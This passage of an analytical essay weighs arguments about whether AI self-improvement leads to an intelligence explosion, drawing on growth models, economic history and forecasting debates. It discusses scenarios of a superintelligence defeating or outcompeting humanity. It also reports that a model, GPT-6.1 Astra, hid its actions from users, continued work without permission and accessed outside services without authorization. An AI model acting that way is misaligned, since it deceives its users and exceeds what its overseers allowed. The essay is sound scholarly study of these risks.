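The same reader of *Summary* questioned the low starting point. David Roodman's 2020 study of world economic history found that growth fits a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time. The claim that a very long trend will roughly continue is not extraordinary. The reader granted that economic growth doesn't imply an explosion in intelligence, but thought a large rise in machine intelligence would be unsurprising in such an economy. Thorstad's paper contains part of an answer. World population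 also followed a hyperbolic curve for a time, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion. A long record of acceleration makes more acceleration less surprising, but it is poor evidence that acceleration will last through several more orders of magnitude.

Another reader asked why an explosion has to be "sustained" at all, since a few days might be enough. Someone defending the paper replied that unsustained growth would be like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The questioner answered that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future, however much longer the growth continues. On that view, an explosion could stop far short of Thorstad's threshold and still matter as much as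 one that crossed it.

*Rebooting the Singularity* turns this into a general strategy. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. In the abstract for a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the speaker similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. Thorstad replies that weaker premises need longer arguments, because if AI gains power more slowly and ends up less dominant, anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain in more detail how it would happen and why nobody would stop it.

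### The support that Chalmers and Bostrom offered

The complaint about missing support is strongest against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

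Thorstad raises two objections to this example, and both seem right. First, it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

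Bostrom offered more evidence, and the dispute over it is less one-sided. To justify assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, he asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. He thought this was roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, citing the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

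Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow from the hardware figures alone. The effort needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteenfold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. Measured in units of hardware capacity, recalcitrance fell steeply, almost as fast as Bostrom supposed. Thorstad's conclusion also requires his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If the right measure of intelligence is performance that rises linearly while hardware grows exponentially, he is correct and Bostrom's model gives no explosion. But if useful research effort grows as even a modest power of hardware capacity, the same figures favour Bostrom.

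### From "possible" to "inevitable"

Good's "unquestionably" is an early case of overclaiming, since he did not say how large or how fast the improvements would be. Yudkowsky's essay for the 1998 discussion went further, listing "facts" about the singularity, including that it happens to every intelligent species and would happen to humanity. He added that English has no word for an informed guess, and later said that he could not be sure. Vinge found the essay appealing and distrusted it for that reason. Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and "darn near inevitable", and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were right, though he added that sometimes both are true.

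Ten years later, the complaint came up in nearly the same form that critics use now. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) defended the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. A commenter called Phil objected that he and others kept saying other outcomes were possible, while Yudkowsky kept giving arguments that "FOOM is possible" and implying that they proved it "inevitable". Phil raised the same objection to the argument about speed. He had said that progress up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and he kept being told that progress must *eventually* be much faster, which he had not denied.

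Yudkowsky's post is more careful than Phil's summary suggests. He recommends asking whether a future is allowed or ruled out, instead of what will happen, and says that conclusions which seem forced should be rare. He also lists three considerations, any one of which he says might be enough for a very fast takeoff: computers might do the research that improves computers, small changes in brain design separate humans from chimpanzees, and an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times more hardware. This is a legitimate way to get from "possible" to "probable", because if three independent routes each had a 30 percent chance of working, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one works.

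That calculation fails if the routes share an obstacle. A 50 percent chance of a bottleneck that would block all three lowers the figure to 33 percent. The parameter critique is largely a list of possible shared obstacles, so adding more routes does not answer it. The post does not estimate the chance of each route or of a shared obstacle, and much of its case for extreme speed is an argument from ignorance about timescales.

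Yudkowsky was willing to bet on his view. In the comments, he accepted 10 dollars in return for a promise to pay 1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without attending to its safety and the world survived. Those terms make sense only for someone who thinks he is very unlikely to have to pay. A participant on the other side, apparently Hanson, was just as confident and put the chance that a single AI would suddenly explode in ability and take over the world below 1 percent, though he said that even a 1 percent risk was serious.

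Recent modellers are more likely to publish ranges. One estimate of the feedback's strength used in *Rebooting the Singularity* has a 90 percent interval that straddles the threshold for an explosion, and the paper's abstract claims only that the hypothesis deserves serious attention. Such claims are conditional, so quoting Good or the young Yudkowsky doesn't rebut them. The ranges can still be wrong, as critics have said of the model behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that came with probability distributions over its dates. A distribution shows how unsure its author is, but if the author guessed its shape and end points, it has no more support than a single guess.

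## The case that ordinary parameter values are enough

Defenders answer that an explosion needs one parameter to be larger than another, and that both can have ordinary values. They can make this case with a model in which ideas get harder to find, which is the main obstacle critics describe.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain how technology grows when discoveries run short. Its central equation is

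dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Ord and other recent modellers apply this equation to AI. A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The parameter λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Two teams may make the same discovery, and large groups spend more time coordinating. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. With λ at 0.6, doubling them makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and with λ at 0.4, about 1.3 times.

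The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is called the "fishing-out" effect. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed workforce can achieve by 29 percent.

If all the researchers are human and their number stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever β is above 0. A then grows more slowly than exponentially, so there is no explosion. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially only because the population had too.

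The result can change once AI does the research. A laboratory's research labour is then its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its AI, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency now counts twice, because it supplies the labour and also determines how hard the next improvement is. Multiplying two powers of A adds their exponents. In a software intelligence explosion, computing power stays fixed, so δC^λ is a constant and takes the place of k in the standard equation. The growth exponent is

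p = 1 + λ − β

An explosion requires p > 1, and therefore λ > β. Many authors state the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Sandberg describes an economic model in which research uses machines as well as people. Even with a fixed population, growth in that model can explode if the exponents on capital and existing technology add up to more than 1, so neither exponent has to reach 1 by itself.

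### Two unremarkable cases

Suppose that β is 0.5, and compare two values of λ.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Returns to research r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Labour needed to keep the growth rate steady when A doubles | 1.78 times as much | 2.38 times as much |
| Labour available when A doubles | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Change in the growth rate when A doubles | up 7 percent | down 7 percent |

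When efficiency, A, doubles, further gains get harder, and the laboratory needs more labour to keep growing at the same percentage rate. With λ at 0.6, it needs 78 percent more, but the doubling of efficiency supplies 100 percent more, so growth speeds up. With λ at 0.4, growth slows because researchers duplicate more of each other's work and the laboratory needs 138 percent more labour, which is more than the doubling supplies.

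These are the highest and lowest exponents from the worked example at the start, where only one of them led to an infinity.

A defender can point out that these values aren't extreme. A λ of 0.6 means that doubling the staff speeds up the work by only about half, and a β of 0.5 means that ideas get substantially harder to find. If λ can't exceed 1, this model reaches the p = 2 of Bostrom's explosive case only when researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Critics can fairly say that forecasters who use p = 2 assume these obstacles away, but p = 1.1 includes both at considerable strength.

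A critic can use the same table to argue that the outcome is too sensitive to the parameters. Lowering λ by 0.2 turns an explosion into slowing growth, and raising β by 0.2 would do the same. It is hard to see how anyone could measure duplication among AI researchers well enough to rule out an error of that size. The two cases support this objection, even though they show that an explosion doesn't need implausible values. They also don't show which value is right, since 0.4 is as ordinary as 0.6. Estimates of r don't settle the matter either. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that r is close to 1, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

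### Whether many weak researchers equal a strong one

Tadepalli objects to the step L = CA because it treats research labour as a single quantity. If only the total mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace an excellent one.

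Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that slow work on some tasks holds up the rest. If A measures efficiency, an explosion again requires λ to exceed β. It also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and very rapid gains in efficiency can't make up for AI taking them over too slowly.

This makes an explosion harder to reach, but one still doesn't require extreme parameter values. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, yet an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking quickly. This partly answers Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck would be enough to stop an explosion, although it assumes that no particular task stays out of AI's reach for good.

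### The knife-edge argument

Defenders can also turn the complaint about special values against people who expect steady exponential progress. In the standard equation, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, which requires λ and β to be exactly equal. Economists call this a knife-edge solution. There is no obvious reason for the two to be equal, since λ describes how much researchers get in each other's way and β describes how fast discoveries run out. If they differ at all, growth eventually accelerates without limit or slows down.

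In 1992, Jones had made a related complaint about models that gave existing technology an exponent of exactly 1 in the research equation, a choice he called arbitrary. On this view, someone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart is making a very precise claim about parameters, perhaps without noticing.

But the argument shows only that p is unlikely to be exactly 1. It gives no reason to think p is above 1 rather than below, and Jones thought the exponent in his equation was probably below 1. Ord also doubts how much the argument proves, because it assumes that the equation uses a power of A.

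Exponential growth can also happen without a knife edge if the research workforce keeps growing for some outside reason. In Jones's equation, when the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that rate, for any positive β. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, a workforce that grows by 10 percent a year eventually makes technology grow by about 8 percent a year. A critic can therefore explain past exponential progress in AI by rising budgets, and expect it to slow when the budgets stop rising. The knife-edge argument is a good reason not to treat exponential growth as the default when computing power is fixed and AI supplies the labour, but it is not a reason to think an explosion is more likely than a slowdown.

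### The argument from economic history

Some defenders point out that faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises, has already happened. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses estimates of world population that go back a million years. Around 300,000 BC there were about a million people, growing by roughly 0.0004 percent a year. In the year 1 there were 170 million, growing by about 0.06 percent a year, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 percent a year.

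Kremer explains this with a feedback loop. Technology limits how many people the land can support. Each person has some chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Better technology therefore supports more people, who improve technology faster. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. When Kremer estimated the relationship, the growth rate was proportional to population raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.4. Any power above 0 makes growth faster than exponential.

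He also found something like a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and so the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If population made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but the evidence fits the loop.

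The loop worked even though ideas were getting harder to find. Kremer combined the historical record with modern growth rates and got figures equivalent to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. Those would make r equal to 2 in the formula for AI, well above the threshold, but it would be a mistake to apply them there. A λ above 1 means that each person becomes more inventive as the population grows, perhaps because cities bring specialists together. That may be true of the whole world over thousands of years, but it is a poor guide to copies of one AI system sharing a laboratory's computers.

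The historical loop was also stronger because, on Kremer's figures, doubling technology let the land support eight times as many people, while doubling AI efficiency only doubles the labour. Population growth could therefore accelerate as long as λ was above a third of β, which is true in both columns of the table. So we can't infer from past acceleration which column describes AI.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits an equation to the value of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. In the version that best fits the data, output becomes infinite around 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman, who doesn't expect infinite output, takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable in the long run and could collapse as well as boom. His range covers random shocks and errors in estimating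 the parameters, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

His own checks give some reason to think it is. He repeatedly fitted the equation to the data up to a given date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all the simulated paths. At all four dates since 1990, output was unusually low compared with the simulated paths, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

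Roodman's work supports the defenders better on another point, that economists often get steady growth by assuming it. In Robert Solow's influential model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. Roodman instead let people invest in technology as they invest in machines and skills. In his illustration, one unit of each input produces one unit of output, and doubling every input, including technology, raises output to 4. Reinvesting that larger output triples every input, from 2 units to 6, and raises output to 36. He found that explosions were the norm under broadly plausible assumptions and could happen even when ideas were getting harder to find.

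The main reply is that the loop has since broken, because better technology no longer brings a matching increase in the number of inventors. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth slows because technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, which raises incomes, and richer people have fewer children.

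According to Sandberg, Hanson found that a few exponential phases fit two million years of world output better than a single accelerating curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If he is right, the growth rate was roughly constant within each era, and the historical record is poor evidence for an exponent above 1. The record would still be evidence that growth can suddenly become more than a hundred times faster.

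Defenders can say that AI would restore the broken link, because better software can give a laboratory more researchers without population growth. This seems right, but it makes the historical argument conditional on AI being able to do the research. It also doesn't support the date of 2047, which comes from extending the old pattern through decades in which the feedback loop no longer worked.

### Several routes to a fast takeoff

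If any one of the three routes in Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* might be enough for a fast takeoff, a defender doesn't have to rely entirely on λ being greater than β.

A sudden, large increase in an AI's hardware could cause a very fast takeoff even when p is below 1, because extra computing power raises C, which increases k and leaves p unchanged. A thousandfold increase in computing power would make progress about 63 times faster with λ at 0.6 and about 16 times faster with λ at 0.4. But heavy duplication would weaken both this route and the one in which computers improve computers, so the two aren't independent.

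One commenter on the post doubted that more hardware brings much more power, because bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of other dolphins, and about as much as humans, without being massively more powerful. This counts against the hardware route more than against Yudkowsky's argument about brain design, which is based on the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains. Another commenter suggested that there might be no smooth curve, only "a random landscape with software being very important". In that case, the step from chimpanzee to human shows that one small change in design had a huge effect, but not that the next small change would have one too.

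A commenter on Yudkowsky's side gave an informal version of the threshold argument. He said an AI working on itself would explode in intelligence as long as each improvement led to more than one further improvement. Like the condition on r, this requires a number above 1, but not a huge one. He expected the process to continue because human intelligence is nowhere near the best possible. That shows there is room to improve, but not that each improvement would lead to more than one other.

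### Chalmers's premise

Chalmers meant to fill the gap in Good's argument with the premise that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that a system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, the successor can do the same, and so can every system after it. After 49 of these small steps, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting level.

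Chalmers's argument depends on the gains being at least proportionate. If the intelligence of the best system a designer can build rises as the 0.9 power of the designer's intelligence, the first gain is still 10 percent, but later gains shrink, and intelligence never gets beyond about 2.6 times its starting level. Chalmers therefore needs evidence that could distinguish an exponent of 1 from 0.9, and a comparison between Turing and an average person can't provide it. The premise also leaves out how long each round takes. If every round takes the same time, a constant 10 percent gain produces only exponential growth.

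Ord's labour explosion avoids this premise because it needs only more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Defenders who rely on it can argue instead about λ and β, which people can at least try to measure. But anyone who predicts that AI systems will also become far more intelligent still needs a premise about how intelligence improves design, and better support for it than Chalmers gave.

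## The reply that uncertain outcomes can still be forecast

If ordinary parameter values can produce either an explosion or a slowdown, a forecaster can offer only a probability. Nielsen argued in his 1998 contribution to Hanson's discussion that most predictions are probabilistic. He took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and proposed that an event is predictable to the degree that people give its possible outcomes different probabilities. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people knew enough to give Clinton a very high probability of winning.

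Under this definition, someone who gives one of four outcomes a 40 percent chance has made a prediction, even though she thinks that outcome probably won't happen. Anyone who defends the strong form of Vinge's thesis must therefore hold that no evidence could ever justify favouring one outcome over another.

Bostrom similarly pointed out that the thesis rules out knowledge of the world after takeoff, which is a much stronger claim than that people know little about it now. Anyone who accepted the thesis would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good result, because they couldn't tell what any present action would lead to. People who try to make a takeoff safer, delay it or speed it up are all relying on some forecast of what comes afterwards.

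In an email exchange that July, Hanson argued that he might spread his probabilities over a wider range of possibilities than an ancestor forecasting in 1898, but would still be more likely to give the right answer a high probability, because he knew about possibilities the ancestor had never considered. Dan Clemmensen answered, "True, but not very helpful." For example, if the ancestor gave 1 percent to what actually happens and Hanson gave it 3 percent, Hanson would have forecast better but still put 97 percent on things that don't happen.

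Nielsen's definition also doesn't require any basis for the probabilities. In 1996, opinion polls and a long record of earlier elections gave people a reason to favour Clinton, but someone who made up unequal probabilities would satisfy the definition just as well. Whether a forecast about superintelligence is useful depends on what supports its probabilities.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

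The economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), argues that nothing supports long-range forecasts about AI. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes that would follow. Cowen thinks people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but not even the medium-term ones. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" towards claims that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and treats every specific scenario, including that one, as a distant possibility. He also warns that people who reason about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together.

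The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), replied that Cowen was arguing from "we can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine". ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared.) Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what to expect, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship was harmless.

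Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three. One is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the risk should be presumed low until somebody produces strong evidence otherwise. This depends on which past events count as similar. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture began have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species appeared and then wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. He says that writers on LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

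Alexander argues that extinction can't be given a probability of about 1 percent just because it is one of a hundred possible futures. That calculation treats all hundred as equally likely and equally specific. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion. Anyone who thought of another hundred peaceful motives could halve the calculated probability of extinction without having learned anything about the ship.

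Alexander's last attempt is a rule that unproven dangers count as zero. He compares this to doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who told people to relax because no study had shown that the virus could spread between humans, even though no study had shown that it couldn't. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent and asks what number Cowen has in mind.

Alexander is right about one step in Cowen's essay, the move from "nobody can foresee this" to "this is a distant possibility". The second statement is itself a forecast, so the first doesn't support it. Real ignorance about whether AI is safe doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk. As a reader of another reply to Cowen noted, it should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists more optimistic.

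But Cowen expects a lot of disruption, some of it bad. He supports and has funded work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Most Americans alive today have known only physical safety and no radical technological change. Cowen argues for going ahead with AI because he thinks this calm will end anyway, so holding AI back would not preserve it. The starship example doesn't address that argument, since nobody in it has to choose between going ahead and holding back.

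But the comparison also depends on forecasts. Cowen expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms. He also expects it to help with other threats to humanity and perhaps to prolong American leadership, and he sees no prospect of international agreement. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, these expectations are as doubtful as the ones he rejects. His case for taking "the plunge" therefore works only if some forecasts about AI are better than others, as his opponents also believe.

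His suspicion of long arguments is better founded. He mocks nine-part arguments for catastrophe, and the arithmetic supports him. If each of nine steps has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a 39 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, the chance falls to 13 percent.

Cowen also made a demand that is harder to meet. According to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he complained that twenty years of serious discussion had not produced a single model of how AI would end the world. He wanted one with explicit assumptions that others could dispute and test against data. Readers suggested several, including Roodman's model of world output and Davidson's model of takeoff speeds, but these forecast growth, not what very capable systems would do to people. Another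 candidate divides the path to catastrophe into steps, from building a powerful system to failing to recover from the damage, and gives each a probability conditional on the one before. This one does model the catastrophe, but nobody has data to test its later steps.

### Limits from physics and computation

Some forecasts about a superintelligence hold no matter what it wants, and Nielsen looked for them among the things it could not do. Under special relativity, if signals could travel faster than light, people could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and several reasons to doubt it, so a superintelligence probably can't send signals faster than light. If one came into existence on Earth tomorrow, it could not affect the nearest star beyond the Sun, about four light years away, for at least four years.

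Nielsen found a similar limit in computer science. Researchers have proved that no method can efficiently solve every case of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, even on a quantum computer. A superintelligence could solve it in principle, but even modestly sized cases would require more time and space than it could ever have.

Nielsen was answering what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the idea that superintelligence will make possible everything physics allows, so trying to predict anything is pointless. He replied that people don't yet know what physics allows. In 1982, for example, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Forecasters can therefore discover new limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be or waiting for new physics.

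These predictions assume that the physical laws we rely on are correct and that the proofs apply to the tasks a superintelligence cares about. The second assumption may not hold, because even if no method solves every case of a problem efficiently, many useful cases may be easy, or an approximate answer may be enough. Nielsen also admitted that such limits are "arguably not so interesting". They rule out sending messages to the past, but they can't be used to predict whether people will still have jobs or be alive. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social and political institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

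Nielsen had suggested that no ordinary computer that fits inside our universe could simulate even a fairly small quantum computer. Hanson asked whether this kind of incomprehensibility would hide everything beyond a singularity, and Nielsen agreed that it wouldn't. Physicists can still prove things about what a quantum computer can and cannot do, even when they can't simulate it step by step.

### Expansion and competition

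Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction requires only that the matter and energy in space be useful for the system's goal, which is true of a great many goals, so nobody has to know the goal exactly. A system whose goal is to relieve pain, prove theorems or make paper clips can do more of it with more resources.

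Not every goal would lead a system to expand. A system whose goal was to finish one task and then stop would have no use for distant stars, and one that valued untouched nature would have a reason to leave them alone. Bostrom's forecast is more likely to hold if many systems exist, because a single system with a goal that favors expansion is enough to start it unless the others prevent it.

The forecast also has consequences that astronomers can look for. Vinge had suggested that the universe seems empty because advanced civilisations are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, arguing that if superintelligences usually spread at close to the speed of light, an empty sky is evidence that few have arisen within reach of us. On Vinge's view, it is almost no evidence of how many have arisen. Nobody has found a way to settle this, but the forecast is specific enough to conflict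 with another explanation of something we observe.

Bostrom thought that competition would make behaviour still easier to predict. If several independent agents compete, economics can help predict what they will do. An agent that wastes resources falls behind one that doesn't, so the agents that remain after a long contest will mostly be efficient, whatever they wanted at the start. This assumes that competition continues. Bostrom suspected that there might be only one agent, in which case it could waste resources without being outcompeted. Several agents could also agree to stop competing.

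Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would compete with humans at all. Richard Feynman, for example, was extremely intelligent but never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called dominant on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly occupy different niches. Nielsen thought that superintelligent machines might likewise settle in a niche that people don't use. Whether the niches stay separate depends on which resources the system seeks and how much of them. If Bostrom is right about expansion, it will seek more and more matter and energy, eventually including what people are using.

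### End states without the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how. In the same way, a weaker chess player can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat her.

The chess player knows her opponent is trying to win, but even the builders of a superintelligence might not know its goal. Forecasters have tried to work around this problem in two ways.

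Bostrom tried to forecast a superintelligence's goals by asking who would choose them. In 1998 he expected it to have its creators' values and keep them, so forecasters could list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was created. Each value would put the world on a "track" towards the state that maximizes that value. People could know which track the world was on even though, as Bostrom admitted, they might find it hard to work out the final state, such as the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure, or be unable to imagine what living in it would feel like.

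He acknowledged that the creators might make a serious mistake and give the system values they never intended. If such mistakes are likely, the list of possible tracks grows enormously, and the values of influential people no longer help much in predicting which one will occur.

The other way is to argue that the exact goal doesn't matter. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* (2023), accepts Cowen's agnosticism for almost every technology so far and for AI in the short term, but rejects it for AI above a certain level of capability. He argues that once human intelligence no longer shapes events, most outcomes are disastrous by his values, and that people can reject many of the detailed assumptions and still see this. This answers Cowen's complaint about nine-part arguments, because a conclusion that can be reached in many ways doesn't become less likely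 with each added detail.

But a claim about "most outcomes" has the weakness that Alexander found in the argument from a hundred futures, because it depends on how someone counts outcomes and how likely each one is. Developers train systems on human writing and correct behaviour they dislike, so the systems' goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. This training might make humane goals much more likely than their share of possible goals suggests, or it might produce goals that only resemble humane ones. Predicting the end state requires knowing how training affects goals, which can't be learned by counting outcomes.

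Direct evidence about this has changed quickly. *AI risks* (2023), a blog post on the dispute between Cowen and Alexander, pointed out that computers had become much better at chess, drawing and essays with no sign of turning against their users. It asked why greater skill alone should ever make them do so, any more than greater sharpness would make a knife attack someone. By September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra for failing safety standards, according to Choi Jae-heon's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (2026), a Korean newspaper article. The model had reportedly hidden its actions from users, continued work without permission and accessed outside services without authorization. These reports undermine the blog post's extrapolation, but they don't show what goals a far more capable system would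 have or whether its developers could correct it.

### Probabilities that may only be guesses

People who have thought hard about these questions give very different probabilities. The essay *Wizards and prophets of AI* compares Yudkowsky's certainty of doom with Alexander's 33 percent and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's implied figure of less than 2 percent. It concludes that the deepest disagreement is about how much anyone can know. It describes the less worried side as believing that we face Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on.

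The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), develop this into the most serious objection to Nielsen's approach. They object to governments acting on forecasts of human extinction from AI, though not to researchers or companies making them. A government that restricts people, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and it can't use a number as that justification unless someone can explain where the number came from.

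Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to back up a probability. One is to use a record of similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. They think no such record exists for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps predict whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

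Forecasters can also use a theory to estimate the chance of an event nobody has ever recorded. Astronomers can do this for catastrophic asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how societies govern it.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another.

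| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Expert forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of estimates, at or below | 0.25% | close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Highest quarter of estimates, at or above | 12% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons contained stories about what an AI might do, but hardly any quantitative models.

Forecasters' track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million predictions to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score.

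That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, about a hundred thousand would be enough, but nobody will collect that many either. The same scoring method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report the higher end of her range.

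In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen later examined how far reasonable people might disagree by relating the probability of a singularity within a hundred years to the probabilities of several other claims. Calculations of this kind can give very wide ranges. If a forecast requires three things to happen, and a reasonable person could give each a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the result can be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent. Any single figure in that range would count as a prediction under Nielsen's 1998 definition, but a government deciding what to do would learn very little from the range as a whole.

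A wide range of forecasts can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety rule is worth having if the risk of extinction is above 0.1 percent. Both groups' medians in the tournament are higher than that, so the roughly eightfold difference between them doesn't affect the decision. If the rule were worth having only above 1 percent, the experts' median would justify it but the other group's would not, and nobody could show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that two unsupported estimates don't become evidence just because both are above the threshold.

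The objection that forecasts are unreliable also applies to people who oppose regulation. One reader of the essay accepted the objection but asked how anyone could then be confident that restrictions on AI would increase the risk, as the reader took the essay to claim. Governments still have to choose whether to act, and without usable probabilities nobody can estimate the consequences of either choice well.

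The argument is strongest against forecasts of extinction and weaker against forecasts of takeoff. Researchers have records of how fast AI software improved and how much effort went into it, and equations that connect the two. Those records come from research done mostly by people, so applying them to research done by AI raises a milder form of the same problem of finding similar events. People can also check forecasts about the pace of AI progress within a few years, unlike forecasts about 2100.

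### Forecasting an explosion while calling it uncertain

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and colleagues, September 2026) shows how researchers now handle this uncertainty. It argues that AI could soon compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind current AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

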